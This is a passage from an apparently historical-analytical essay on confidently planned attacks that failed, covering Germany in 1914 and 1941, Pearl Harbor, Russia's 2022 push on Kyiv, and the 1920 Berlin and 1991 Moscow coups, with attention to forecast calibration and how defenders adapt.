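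By now the right wing had marched for weeks in summer heat, often more than 20 kilometres a day. The Belgians had blown up railway bridges and tunnels, so the trains stopped more than 100 kilometres behind the leading troops. About 60 per cent of the army's lorries had broken down. Martin van Creveld, a historian of military supply, argues that these supply problems did not cause the defeat that followed, because the men could live off the harvest and usually got their ammunition. He thinks supply problems would have halted the advance soon afterwards even if the Germans had won.

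Joffre's response did the Germans more damage. From 25 August he moved troops by rail from the eastern end of his line to the western end and built up a new army near Paris. The French were retreating towards the centre of their railway network, while the Germans were advancing on foot away from theirs. By one count, the three armies of the German right wing had 24.5 divisions and faced 17.5 on 23 August and 41 by 6 September. Keeping the two corps that Moltke sent east would have added four divisions, which would still have left the Germans outnumbered.

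The German First Army had meanwhile turned south-east and passed east of Paris, which exposed its flank to the new French army. The French attacked on 5 September, near the river Marne. The First Army swung west to meet them, which opened a gap of some 40 kilometres between it and the neighbouring German army. British and French troops marched into the gap. Moltke was over 200 kilometres away in Luxembourg with poor wireless links, and sent a lieutenant colonel to judge the situation for him. On 9 September, less than six weeks after Germany mobilised, the right wing began to retreat.

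Friction wore the Germans down, but defender adaptation, meaning the changes a defender makes once the attack begins, explains more of the failure. German planners knew that France had good railways, and their plan depended on beating the French army before Joffre could use them.

### What the Germans expected in 1941

On 31 July 1940 Hitler told a small group of generals that he had decided to invade the Soviet Union. *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that he wanted it "finished off in one go". He thought spending a winter there would be hazardous, and the spring thaw and autumn rains turned most Soviet roads to mud, so the army had at most five months. German staff studies estimated that the campaign would take eight weeks, or ten at most. Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* (2019) gives the generals' estimate as eleven to fourteen weeks,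 but that included a three-week pause for resupply, without which the two estimates nearly agree.

The German army committed 148 divisions to the main invasion force, about three-quarters of its field strength, with 3,350 tanks, 600,000 motor vehicles and 625,000 horses. Its mobile divisions were to break through, surround the Soviet armies west of the rivers Dvina and Dnieper, and destroy them before they could withdraw. German intelligence reported that the Soviets lacked the reserves to replace those armies. The generals expected the Soviet government to collapse, after which their troops would mainly have to occupy territory.

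The Germans had several reasons to expect the Soviet Union to collapse. Stalin had shot, imprisoned or dismissed tens of thousands of officers in the purges that began in 1937, including every military district commander and every corps commander. The Red Army had performed badly against much smaller Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and the Germans paid little attention to how fast it learned and went on to win. They had defeated France only a year earlier. They also despised the Soviet population as racially inferior, and Megargee thinks that only this can explain why officers who served one totalitarian state assumed that another would collapse at the first defeat.

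The evidence that Germany's leaders expected to win in 1941 is unusually good. On 11 June, before the invasion of the Soviet Union had begun, Hitler issued a directive for the period after it. He planned to leave sixty divisions to guard the conquered territory and move the rest elsewhere by late autumn. War production in 1941 stayed at the 1940 level, and supplies of men, equipment and ammunition were barely enough for the short campaign the generals had forecast. The war diary of Franz Halder, chief of the army general staff, is an important source but needs care because he edited it heavily after the war. However, a defeated general would be more likely to remove foolish predictions than to invent them, so the ones that survive are probably genuine.

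Hermann Göring, head of the air force, and Erich Raeder, head of the navy, would have preferred to avoid a second front while Germany was still fighting Britain. They worried about the strain on German forces, but neither seems to have argued that the Red Army would withstand the invasion.

### The forecasts from London and Washington

Most outsiders with access to intelligence also expected the Soviet Union to lose. At dinner on 21 June, Churchill said that Russia "will assuredly be defeated", according to his private secretary's diary (quoted in Lytton 2012, *In the House of Rimmon*). The table compares British and American officials' forecasts with the German ones. The last column measures time from the invasion on 22 June.

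| Who made the forecast | How long the campaign would last | Soviet defeat by |
|---|---|---|
| German staff studies | 8 to 10 weeks | 31 August |
| German generals, with a pause for resupply | 11 to 14 weeks | 28 September |
| Sir Stafford Cripps, British ambassador in Moscow | 3 to 4 weeks | 20 July |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | "a few months at the outside" | autumn |
| War Plans Division, US War Department | 1 to 3 months | 22 September |

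Although Britain badly needed the Soviets to survive, Cripps expected them to be defeated sooner than the German staff did. A minister who knew General Noel Mason-MacFarlane, the head of the British military mission to Moscow, wrote that the general doubted the Russians would last three weeks. The British public's views varied more. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Weekly Report* (1941) for the first full week of the campaign found opinions about it ranging from extreme reserve to complacency, although the main effect of the news was to cheer people up.

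British and American officials had no stake in the German plan, but they relied on much the same evidence as the German planners. Both groups had seen the Soviet purges, the fiasco in Finland and the collapse of France. When the Soviet ambassador asked Lord Beaverbrook, the British minister of supply, about opening a second front, Beaverbrook wanted to know whether the Soviets would really fight or whether the same thing would happen as in France. Because the forecasts rested on the same few facts, their agreement was little better evidence than a single forecast would have been.

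British officials changed their minds quite quickly. On 4 July the British military attaché in Turkey reported that the German embassy there, which had first spoken of a campaign of six to eight weeks, now spoke of at least three months. Three days later Reginald Leeper, a Foreign Office official, wrote that German tactics were "a policy of hit or miss" which had so far always succeeded. He argued that the Soviet Union, being as totalitarian as Germany, had accepted the demands of total war as France had not. Leeper offered this as a possibility, not a prediction. By the end of July, in Lytton's account, British leaders increasingly expected a long Soviet resistance.

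American army intelligence took longer to change its view. On 18 July the War Department's *Strategical Estimate of the Situation* (1941) still assumed a Soviet defeat, and forecast that by July 1942 Germany would occupy the country as far as Lake Baikal, over 4,000 kilometres east of Moscow, and possibly as far as the Pacific. The British and American governments had much the same scraps of news, but the British also had officers in Moscow and were reading German signals. Reports from the front were still poor for everyone, and in late June Soviet leaders themselves often had little idea where their armies were.

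### How the invasion failed

The invasion surprised the Soviets completely. Within hours the Germans held every bridge over the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern end of the Carpathians, and they destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. By 1 July they had killed or captured more than 400,000 soldiers in the central sector alone. Soviet generals had some warning, because the Soviet side had lost a war game of a German attack in January. They had assumed that a war between two such large countries would begin with several days of border skirmishes while both sides mobilised.

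On 3 July Halder wrote in his diary that it was probably no exaggeration to say the campaign had been won in fourteen days. The same day his deputy, Friedrich Paulus, circulated a memorandum on operations to follow the campaign. On 11 August Halder wrote that Germany had reckoned with about 200 enemy divisions and had now counted 360. He added that the divisions were poorly armed and often poorly led, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen."

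Figures that Megargee takes from David Glantz, an American historian of the Red Army, show where the extra divisions came from. By 1 August the Soviets had formed 144 new divisions and lost 46, leaving 401, so they must have started with about 303. Of the 247 divisions that the Germans had not allowed for, 103 already existed on 22 June and the Soviets created the other 144 afterwards. The comparison is rough, because Glantz's total covers the whole country and many of the new divisions were weak, but it shows that the Germans made two different errors. A better intelligence service could have found the 103 existing divisions. The other 144 did not exist yet, but it might have asked how many men the Soviets could call up. By 1 July they had called up another 5.3 million.

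The Germans also misjudged the size and location of the Soviet army. They believed it had 2 million men in all, when it had over 5 million, yet they overestimated the number of units near the western border by 30 to 50 per cent. Both mistakes made the plan look better, because they suggested that nearly the whole army was at the frontier and that destroying it there would end the war. In fact, much of the army was too far from the frontier to be destroyed there.

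The new divisions gained time, and the German supply system was built to work for only a few weeks. The objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the start line. Soviet railways used a different gauge, and more than four-fifths of the roads were little better than cart tracks. In the first month, the number of working transport vehicles fell by 25 to 30 per cent. The CIA's *Eastern Front Turning Point*, which reviews a wartime American attempt to estimate German supply problems, puts the supply lines in December at almost a thousand miles longer than in June. Megargee adds that casualties were worse than the planners had anticipated, but this is less certain, because by another count the army had allowed for 275,000 casualties by the end of August and suffered about 257,000.

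In August Hitler's generals wanted to attack Moscow, where they thought the Soviets would commit and lose their last forces. Hitler disagreed and sent part of the central army group south. Within a month it had helped surround Kiev, where the Germans captured over 600,000 soldiers. The attack on Moscow began in early October, and the Soviets lost another million men, including more than 685,000 taken prisoner. On 5 October Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote that the last great collapse was immediately ahead. Then the annual autumn rains came, and lorries sank in the mud. On 24 October Wagner wrote that the war would not end that year.

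Hindsight makes memoirs poor evidence, and within five months of the invasion it was already distorting how German commanders described their original forecast. A strategic assessment of 1 September, approved by Hitler, discussed what to do if the campaign did not destroy Soviet resistance in 1941. It described this as something the high command had "always calculated" might happen. In November Halder told his staff that Germany could not completely destroy the enemy that year, and that naturally they had known this from the start. In July he had written nearly the opposite in his diary.

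Halder still wanted to attack once more. On 13 November he met the chiefs of staff of the armies in the east and proposed advances far beyond Moscow, and almost everyone objected. The average infantry division was at 65 per cent strength and the average armoured division at 35 per cent. When the supply officer of the central army group explained how precarious the situation was, Halder clapped him on the back and told him that war also took a little luck. The attack resumed on 15 November and stalled in early December. Winter clothing sat in depots in Poland. Days after German intelligence judged the Soviets too exhausted to attack, they attacked with a reserve that included troops from Siberia. Stalin had released those troops after learning that Japan did not intend to attack the Soviet Union.

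Historians date the failure differently. *The German Blitzkrieg Against the USSR, 1941* (Kokoshin, 2016) dates the end of the blitzkrieg to the defeat outside Moscow in December. David Stahel argues that Germany had already failed by August, when its armoured divisions were worn out and had not broken the Red Army. Even the German high command had to admit failure in December, but August is the better date for the failure of a decisive attack, because by then the Soviets were replacing divisions faster than they lost them.

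Some of Hitler's generals later blamed him for attacking Kiev before Moscow. An earlier attack might have taken Moscow, but it would have ended the war only if the Soviet government had then collapsed, and the whole plan rested on that untested assumption.

The compounding risk of a ten-step plan explains surprisingly little of this failure. Most of the early steps worked, several of them better than planned. The decisive mistake was assuming that the Soviets could not replace the armies they lost at the frontier. They had more troops than the Germans knew and raised new ones quickly. Poor supply then kept the Germans from simply taking longer to win. Overconfidence made these problems worse. Some people in the western Soviet Union had welcomed the Germans as liberators from Stalin, but German leaders expected an easy win and saw no reason to offer them anything. The Germans murdered civilians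 and starved prisoners on a scale that left the Soviets no choice but to fight on.

### Pearl Harbor

Japan imported most of its oil, and the United States cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They expected the American Pacific Fleet, based at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, to interfere. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, had proposed striking it first. In January 1941 he wrote to the navy minister that Japan should try to decide the war on its first day by hitting the Americans so hard that their morale would not recover.

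According to Fumimaro Konoe, then prime minister, Yamamoto told him in 1940 that he could run wild for the first six months or a year of a war with the United States, but had no confidence at all in what would happen after that. Yamamoto had lived in America and seen its factories. Other officers doubted that even the raid would work. In a table-top exercise in September 1941, the umpires at first ruled that the Americans had spotted the fleet and sunk some of its carriers. The naval general staff resisted the plan until Yamamoto threatened to resign.

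The government was hardly more certain. That August, young officials and officers at its Total War Research Institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. The outline for ending the war that Japan's leaders approved in November relied on Germany defeating Britain and on the Americans then losing the will to continue. The Soviet counter-offensive outside Moscow began two days before the raid.

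Japan kept the raid secret, so few outsiders could have had a view of it. The War Department estimate of July 1941 had described Japan's army as practically contained by China and its government as waiting to see how the war in Russia turned out. It listed Indochina, Siberia and the Indian Ocean as places where Japan might move, and did not mention Hawaii. On 14 December, after the raid, the German high command's planners judged that Japan's entry had overturned the strategy of Britain and the United States, and that neither could mount any major action before the autumn of 1942. The planners were right about the date, since the Allies landed in North Africa that November, but they wrongly expected Germany to have beaten the Soviet Union by then.

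On the morning of 7 December about 350 aircraft from six carriers attacked in two waves. They sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour, destroyed more than 180 aircraft and killed some 2,400 Americans. Japan lost 29 aircraft and 64 men. But the American carriers were at sea, and the Japanese did not bomb the fuel tanks or the repair yards. The harbour was shallow enough for the Americans to raise most of the sunken ships, and six of the eight battleships returned to service. At the battle of Midway in June 1942, at the end of Yamamoto's first six months, American carriers sank four of the six carriers that had launched the raid.

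Japan's attempt to break American morale with the raid failed within a day. On 12 August 1941 the House of Representatives had voted 203 to 202 to extend the terms of men drafted into the army. On 8 December it voted 388 to 1 for war. A Japanese official could reasonably have read the August vote as a sign of weak resolve. James Fearon's account of war, in which a government cannot see how determined its rival is, explains only part of the failure, because much of the determination that defeated Japan did not exist until the attack created it. The other cause of Japan's defeat was American industry, and the evidence of its strength was public. In July 1940 Congress had already ordered enough new ships to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent.

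Pearl Harbor therefore only partly meets the test for inclusion. Its planners thought the raid might work and hoped it would shorten the war, but the man who conceived it gave Japan little chance in a long one. His forecast was rather good, so Japan's defeat is weak evidence that confident planners misjudge their chances. The raid is a better example of an attack that achieves its immediate aim but rests on a bad prediction of how the victim will respond.

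| Case | Planners' confidence | Outside observers' confidence | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany against France, 1914 | High in the timetable, but Moltke had doubts about a quick war | Divided | Defender adaptation: the French moved troops by rail to outnumber the German right wing |
| Germany against the Soviet Union, 1941 | Very high, with plans for what would follow victory | High in London and Washington, falling in London by late July | Hidden strength and defender adaptation: more Soviet divisions than expected, and new ones raised quickly |
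| Japan at Pearl Harbor, 1941 | Moderate for the raid, low for a long war | Raid not foreseen; Germany hopeful afterwards | Misjudged resolve: the attack united the Americans |

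## Russia's attempt to take Kyiv in 2022

Early on 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south, and sent its main force towards the capital, Kyiv. Russian planners allowed ten days for the invasion, and some Western forecasts had Kyiv falling within three days. After five weeks the Russians gave up and withdrew from the north. As in 1941, the attacker and most informed outsiders made the same wrong forecast, and this time both put it in writing beforehand.

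Most of the evidence about the Russian plan comes from two reports published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The first is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, in which Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) draw on captured Russian orders and Ukrainian General Staff data. They ask readers to treat the report as testimony, not scholarship, because they cannot publish much of the data. Two of the four also took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. Their account of the plan is stronger than their account of the fighting, because it rests partly on documents that Russian officers wrote for their own use, while the data on the fighting come from the Ukrainian side.

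### A ten-day plan

In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's security service, began planning the occupation of Ukraine. It had surveys suggesting that Ukrainians were politically apathetic, distrusted their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, assured the security services that his army could do its part. A small group of officials then drew up a plan, which assumed that Russia would move too fast for foreign help to matter, that pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once Ukraine's leaders were gone, that control of heating, electricity and money would keep everyone else quiet, and that the Russian army would win any battles it had to fight.

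Russia planned to surround Kyiv with two groups of forces, one on each side of the river Dnipro. Airborne troops would land by helicopter at Hostomel, an airfield on the city's north-western edge, to open a way in for reinforcements. Ground columns were to reach their positions around Kyiv within 13 to 18 hours. Russian agents and special forces would kill or capture the government, and a coerced parliament would then ban resistance in the name of peace.

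According to a timetable that the Ukrainians captured from the 1st Guards Tank Army, the army would be dealing with "individual scattered units" by the tenth day. Russian planners left power stations and railways off the target list because they expected to need them. Like Hitler's June 1941 directive for the period after victory, the timetable and the target list are good evidence that the planners really expected to win.

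Much of that confidence came from the FSB's belief in its agents. *Preliminary Lessons from Russia's Unconventional Operations During the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds, 2023) describes a network of senior Ukrainian officials and politicians, each with his own clients. Many of these clients thought they were doing favours for a fellow Ukrainian. In autumn 2021, agents began taking holidays at short notice in Turkey, Cyprus and Egypt, where they met their Russian handlers.

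The planners expected some of these people, officials in the middle ranks, to stop answering messages or leave their posts, so that orders from Kyiv would not reach the troops. Others would tell local commanders that resistance would only waste lives. None of them had to stage a coup. In the first three days, Russians phoned or texted all of Ukraine's generals and nearly all its colonels with the same advice. The plan exploited people's uncertainty about what others would do, which can also decide whether a coup succeeds.

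In some places it worked. The head of security at the Chornobyl nuclear plant advised its guards to surrender, and the Russians took the plant within two hours. In the south, Kherson and Melitopol fell with very little fighting.

Some Russians had doubts. According to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*, which summarises the second RUSI report, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service told President Putin that his people needed more time, but Putin refused to wait. Watling and colleagues infer that Putin's government told the intelligence services to prepare an occupation by a certain date without asking them whether it would work. They also describe a systemic habit in the services of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors, in a passage quoted in The Washington Post's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* (2023).

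### What secrecy bought and what it cost

Even deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff learned of the invasion only days beforehand. Most units received their orders in the last 24 hours. They set off short of ammunition, fuel, food and maps, without properly working communications, and with little idea of what the operation was for.

This secrecy helped the Russians. Ukrainian intelligence listened to the units massing in Belarus and heard men who did not believe they were going to war. Despite repeated Western warnings, it concluded that the threat to Kyiv was a feint and that the main attack would come in Donbas, the eastern region where the two countries had been fighting since 2014. Ukraine therefore kept about half of its manoeuvre brigades in Donbas. It had one around Kyiv, along with two artillery brigades. Zabrodskyi and colleagues report that the Russians outnumbered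 the defenders by twelve to one on the main road south from Belarus.

Keeping the Russian troops ignorant of the plan helped fool the Ukrainians, but it also left the troops unfit to use the advantage this gave them. The secrecy also meant that very few people saw the whole plan and could object to it. No independent team seems to have tested it from the enemy's side. The plan included no fallback and no points at which commanders should stop and reconsider. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong.

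### The five weeks

The invasion began with missiles and air strikes. Within 48 hours the Russians had struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites, but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones, which the Ukrainians had moved a few hours before the strikes began. The strikes opened a gap in the air defences along the Dnipro, and two waves of ten helicopters flew down it to the airfield at Hostomel. The Ukrainians shot down two helicopters from the first wave. The rest landed their troops, but Ukrainian artillery shelled them heavily and a mechanised counter-attack drove them off the airfield. Russian ground forces took it the next day, but by then the runway was too damaged for transport aircraft.

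Meanwhile the ground columns drove south by road, with orders to bypass resistance. Soldiers arrived in towns with their weapons unloaded. Some had maps so old that whole towns were missing, so they asked residents for their location. The residents reported them, and Ukrainian artillery opened fire. Units that had never coordinated their routes jammed the same junctions. Even so, on the second day Ukrainian commanders were far from sure they could stop the advance.

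The Ukrainians sent a large part of their special forces to the threatened road. They also called up reservists and formed extra infantry battalions from military cadets and their teachers. Ukraine had many more trained people than the Russians had allowed for. Its army had long been weakened by bad pay and high turnover, but as a result the country was full of former soldiers. The Russian planners had assumed that Ukraine could raise only 40,000 additional troops, apparently because they expected to win before it could call up more.

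President Volodymyr Zelensky stayed in Kyiv. On the evening of 25 February he posted a video of himself and his senior officials standing in the street outside his office. Anyone in the army or the bureaucracy who was waiting to find out whether the state still existed could now see that it did.

By the third day Russian commanders knew that the plan had gone badly wrong. Their air force began changing its tactics at once, because it flew from bases in Russia where headquarters still worked normally. The ground forces took until late March to change theirs. Their battalion groups had been put together recently, about half the men in them had never worked together, and senior officers often did not know where the groups were. The Ukrainians were listening to Russian radio traffic at this level. In March only 10 to 20 per cent of it concerned directing combat, and most of the rest was about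 where units were.

The defenders also opened hydraulic works on the Irpin, a small river west of Kyiv, which raised the water by 50 to 70 centimetres and made the river a serious obstacle. Two artillery brigades did more to stop the Russians than the shoulder-fired anti-tank missiles that became famous. Across the country, Russia had about twice as many guns and rocket launchers as Ukraine, but Ukraine matched its artillery fire for the first six weeks.

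Once the Russian general commanding the northern force understood the situation clearly, he had to either break through west of Kyiv or withdraw. He tried to break through, but he could not bring up enough guns or ammunition and lost a great many men. His troops had withdrawn by 2 April.

The Russians fought much better at Mariupol, a port in the south-east, where they had expected fierce resistance. Their commanders understood that the aim was to take the city, changed their methods after early losses, and eventually captured it. Much of the army's poor performance near Kyiv was therefore due to the plan and the secrecy around it rather than to the soldiers.

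### The forecasts in the West

*The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) collected 181 analyses of the two armies and the coming war, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. It found near unanimity among specialists on the Russian military. The table gives some of the bolder forecasts. One came from scholars at CSIS, the Washington think tank that later published Cohen and O'Brien's study, and is quoted in The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?*

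| Who made the forecast | When | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars at CSIS | November 2021 | Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours" |
| *The Economist* | 29 January 2022 | Russia could perhaps reach Kyiv as easily as American forces reached Baghdad in 2003 |
| Chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as reported | Early February 2022 | Kyiv could fall within 72 hours |
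| US briefings, as Senator Angus King recalled them | Before the invasion | Kyiv would fall in 3 days and Ukraine in 2 weeks |

The 72-hour estimate is second-hand. *How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) states that the chairman reportedly gave it to members of Congress. King's version comes from a Senate hearing that May, where he pressed the head of military intelligence about it. The general did not dispute the figures and replied that his agency had been focused on the Russian forces. The Baghdad comparison is less bold than it sounds, because American forces took about three weeks to reach and capture the city.

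In a foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study, the historian Hew Strachan attributes the mistake so many specialists made to eight shared assumptions, including that the war would be short and that professional soldiers would beat conscripts. Analysts also started from national totals, which gave Russia 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000 and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But Russia had brought only about 175,000 troops to the border, for a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Strachan argues that this was far too few, and that Russia did not reach, or even seek, a local superiority of three to one. If Zabrodskyi and colleagues are right that Russia outnumbered Ukraine twelve to one north of Kyiv, Strachan is wrong about the place that mattered most, though his point holds for the front as a whole.

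Analysts had also paid Ukraine very little attention. British, American and Canadian officers had been training its army for years and knew how much it had improved. British officials filed their trainers' reports under defence engagement and did not pass them to the people assessing Ukraine's chances. Some of the few dissenters were retired officers who had worked with the Ukrainians. Some of the missing information was therefore already in Western governments' files, unlike the hidden strength in Fearon's account of war.

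Strachan adds that Americans expected Russia to fight as they would have, starting with an air campaign like the one against Iraq in 2003. Cohen and O'Brien also point out that between 10 and 20 analysts dominated the field and largely confirmed one another's views. Their agreement therefore added little to the evidence, as with the British and American forecasts of 1941.

Cohen and O'Brien chose this case because the experts had got it wrong, and they analysed it with hindsight. They did not do the same analysis for a war that specialists had predicted correctly, so they can't show that the habits they criticise usually lead to error. Many of the pieces also described what Russia *could* do, which is a weaker claim than predicting what it would do.

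### Could better analysts have got it right?

Bettina Renz, a specialist on the Russian military, argues that nobody could realistically have expected a more accurate forecast of events in the fog of war, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* She thinks the West made a worse mistake earlier, when Russia's easy annexation of Crimea in 2014 persuaded it that Putin was a master strategist.

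In January 2022 no outsider could have known whether Zelensky would stay in Kyiv, and he may not have known himself. Hardly anyone in the Russian army knew that it would go to war without telling its own battalions beforehand. An analyst who had correctly judged the Ukrainians' training and morale would still have had to guess at these things and how they would interact.

Cohen and O'Brien have a chapter on excuses of this kind. They reject the claims that an outside shock upset a sound forecast, that the forecast nearly came true, that politics is too uncertain to predict, and that an unlikely outcome happened to occur. The last excuse on their list is that the analysts made the right mistake, presumably because overrating an enemy is safer than underrating him. But they argue that the error did harm. Governments held back weapons from Ukraine partly because they thought it would lose before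 it could use them.

Renz seems right that no amount of study could have shown in January that Kyiv would hold. But if war is as unpredictable as she says, nobody had good reason to predict confidently that the capital would fall in hours. An analyst who had compared the size of the invasion force with the length of the front, and read what the trainers wrote, might have put Russia's chance of a quick victory at 60 per cent instead of 95. That forecast would still have favoured the wrong outcome, but it would have given readers much better reason to send arms and plan for a long war. Better analysis could probably have improved the forecasts' calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often things happen) without making any single forecast reliable.

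### How close the plan came

Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe that the Russian plan could have succeeded with competent execution, and that it came much closer than most people realize. RUSI, which published their report, had also published one of the forecasts that Cohen and O'Brien quote, so it has some stake in the forecast having been nearly right. But their view has some support, because the Russians achieved surprise and a huge local advantage in numbers, and in the south they showed that speed could win territory without popular support.

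Holding the airfield at Hostomel on the first day would probably not have been enough for Russia to take Kyiv. Ukraine's air defences were too disorganised to act together for about 24 hours, so some transport aircraft might have got through. But the Ukrainians had already shown that their artillery could reach the runway, and soldiers all over the country carried anti-aircraft missiles. The aircraft would have been landing lightly equipped troops under fire, beside a city of nearly three million people. Russia also held the airfield from the second day until its retreat, and still could not surround Kyiv. If the extra day would have mattered, it would have been for morale, because fresh troops on the edge of Kyiv that first evening might have convinced waverers that the city was lost.

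Warning the troops a week earlier looks more promising. They could have brought fuel, maps and working radios, and judging by Mariupol, they would probably have fought better. But the Ukrainians had dismissed the threat to Kyiv partly because the Russian soldiers were plainly unprepared. If Ukraine had seen a week of preparation, it might well have moved brigades north before the invasion, instead of ordering the redeployment only about seven hours before it began.

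Waiting until summer, as the intelligence chief wanted, would have given the Russians firmer ground and more time to prepare their agents, but it would also have helped Ukraine. Ukraine's volunteer defence force was less than two months old in February and barely had a chain of command, and its navy was due to receive its first battalion of modern anti-ship missiles in April.

A run of small successes is harder to rule out. Watling and colleagues think the unreliable agents would have mattered much less if the army had taken its first objectives, because many people would then have switched to the winning side. But the army had counted on the agents to keep resistance scattered while it took those objectives, so each half of the plan needed the other to work first. The plan worked in Kherson but failed around Kyiv, and nobody had written orders for that case.

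## Coups that held the advantage and collapsed

The Russian plan for Kyiv relied partly on Ukrainian officials disobeying their government. Coups depend almost entirely on such people. The plotters usually start inside the state, already commanding troops or ministries, and they need soldiers, clerks and train drivers to keep following their orders after the coup begins. Plotters had this initial advantage in Berlin in 1920, Moscow in 1991, Turkey in 2016 and South Korea in 2024. The longest of these coups lasted five days and the shortest about six hours.

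The evidence that the plotters expected to win is weaker than it is for the invaders of 1941 and 2022. None of the plotters left anything as explicit as the Russian timetable for the tenth day. Those in Berlin, Moscow and Turkey also faced a deadline, so they may have acted because waiting looked worse, as Moltke did in 1914.

### Berlin, March 1920

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men. The government also had to disband the Freikorps, volunteer units of former soldiers that it had used against left-wing uprisings. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered the dissolution of the Ehrhardt Brigade, a Freikorps of about 5,000 men camped west of Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops in Berlin and much of northern and eastern Germany, refused to accept the order. He was already in touch with Wolfgang Kapp,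 a nationalist official from East Prussia who wanted an authoritarian government.

On 10 March Lüttwitz demanded new elections, a cabinet of experts and that the brigade be kept. President Friedrich Ebert refused, and Noske removed the general from his command. The police were looking for Kapp. Lüttwitz drove to the brigade's camp and asked its leader, Hermann Ehrhardt, whether he could march that night, but Ehrhardt wanted another day. Kapp's circle had talked about a coup for months, but the coup began on about two days' notice, before Kapp had a full list of ministers.

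The brigade set off late on 12 March. In the small hours Noske asked the senior officers in Berlin to defend the government quarter, and nearly all of them refused. Hans von Seeckt, the most influential, refused and supposedly told him that the army does not fire on the army. Ebert and most of his ministers left by car for Dresden, and later moved on to Stuttgart. Soon after dawn on Saturday 13 March the brigade marched through the Brandenburg Gate without a fight, and Kapp declared himself chancellor.

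Lüttwitz seems to have believed that the army would follow him, and events that night gave him some reason to. But several of his generals had opposed a coup, and leaders of two right-wing parties who shared his demand for elections had advised him against using force. We can only infer from outsiders' actions whether they expected the coup to succeed. On the first day, the German People's Party, a conservative liberal party, issued a statement that treated the new government as an established fact. The ministers' flight is harder to interpret, since they would have had to leave an undefended building whether or not they expected Kapp to last.

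A call for a general strike went out on the Saturday in the names of Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers, and the trade unions joined it. By Monday about twelve million people had stopped work. Berlin had no trains, trams, gas or electricity, and Kapp struggled to publish his proclamations because the printers were on strike. Senior civil servants stayed at home or refused to take instructions from him. The central bank would not pay out money without an authorised official's signature. According to a story that may be embellished, Kapp suggested that Ehrhardt take the money by force, and Ehrhardt refused because he thought robbing a bank was not an officer's job.

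Commanders in East Prussia and Silesia had recognised Kapp, but many in the west and south were waiting to see who would win. Over the weekend, cautious generals could think Kapp might last. From Monday, each day that Berlin didn't function gave them another reason to stay out. On 17 March an engineer battalion in the capital turned on its pro-Kapp officers, and the security police told Kapp to go. He resigned, claiming he had achieved his aims, and left for Sweden. Lüttwitz gave up the same evening.

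The military part of the plan had worked without a casualty. But Kapp and Lüttwitz had no answer to a strike, because the five thousand soldiers who could occupy a power station could not run the country's railways. They were unprepared even though striking workers had helped to bring down the German monarchy sixteen months earlier.

### Moscow, August 1991

In the summer of 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, negotiated a treaty that would transfer much of the central government's power to the republics. The first republics were due to sign it on 20 August. Several of the central government's leaders expected to lose their jobs, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, had secretly recorded Gorbachev discussing whom to replace.

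In August 1991, eight senior Soviet figures formed a State Committee on the State of Emergency. They included KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, defence minister Dmitry Yazov, interior minister Boris Pugo, prime minister Valentin Pavlov and vice-president Gennady Yanayev. Together they had formal command of nearly all the country's soldiers, police and security forces. They brought about 4,000 soldiers and several hundred tanks and armoured vehicles into Moscow.

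The KGB had reportedly ordered 250,000 pairs of handcuffs, which is evidence that it prepared for the coup but not that it was confident of success. Other testimony suggests there was doubt about the plan. In early August, Kryuchkov had asked two KGB officers and a paratroop general, Pavel Grachev, to assess a state of emergency. They later said that they had advised against it and that he had answered that it would be too late after the treaty.

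The committee also appears to have hoped that Gorbachev would approve the emergency or step aside. On the afternoon of Sunday 18 August, a delegation arrived at his holiday villa in Crimea, where the KGB had cut the telephones. He refused to sign, so one of the committee's main predictions had failed before any tanks reached Moscow. Some of the plotters later claimed he had been ambiguous, but they left without his signature, and the committee told the country that he was ill.

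**Monday 19 August.** State radio and television announced the emergency at six in the morning. Alpha, the KGB's elite assault group, had surrounded the country house of Boris Yeltsin, who had been elected president of Russia, the largest republic, that June. Alpha received no order to seize him, and he drove to the Russian parliament building, the White House. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside it and called the committee's actions illegal. Yanayev's hands shook at a televised press conference early that evening, and a young journalist asked him whether he understood that he had carried out a coup. The main evening news then showed Yeltsin on his tank. After dark, the crews of about ten tanks switched to the parliament's side.

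On Tuesday 20 August, tens of thousands of people gathered around the White House. Officers in the defence ministry planned an assault for early on Wednesday. General Alexander Lebed, who had seen the barricades, reported that it would kill many people. Grachev delayed, and Alpha's officers told their commander that they would not go in.

**Wednesday 21 August.** Shortly after midnight, three young men died when a crowd tried to stop armoured vehicles in an underpass nearby. No assault followed. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of Moscow, and several of the plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev, who refused to meet them. Gorbachev flew back to Moscow that night on a plane that also carried Kryuchkov, whom Russian officials arrested when it landed.

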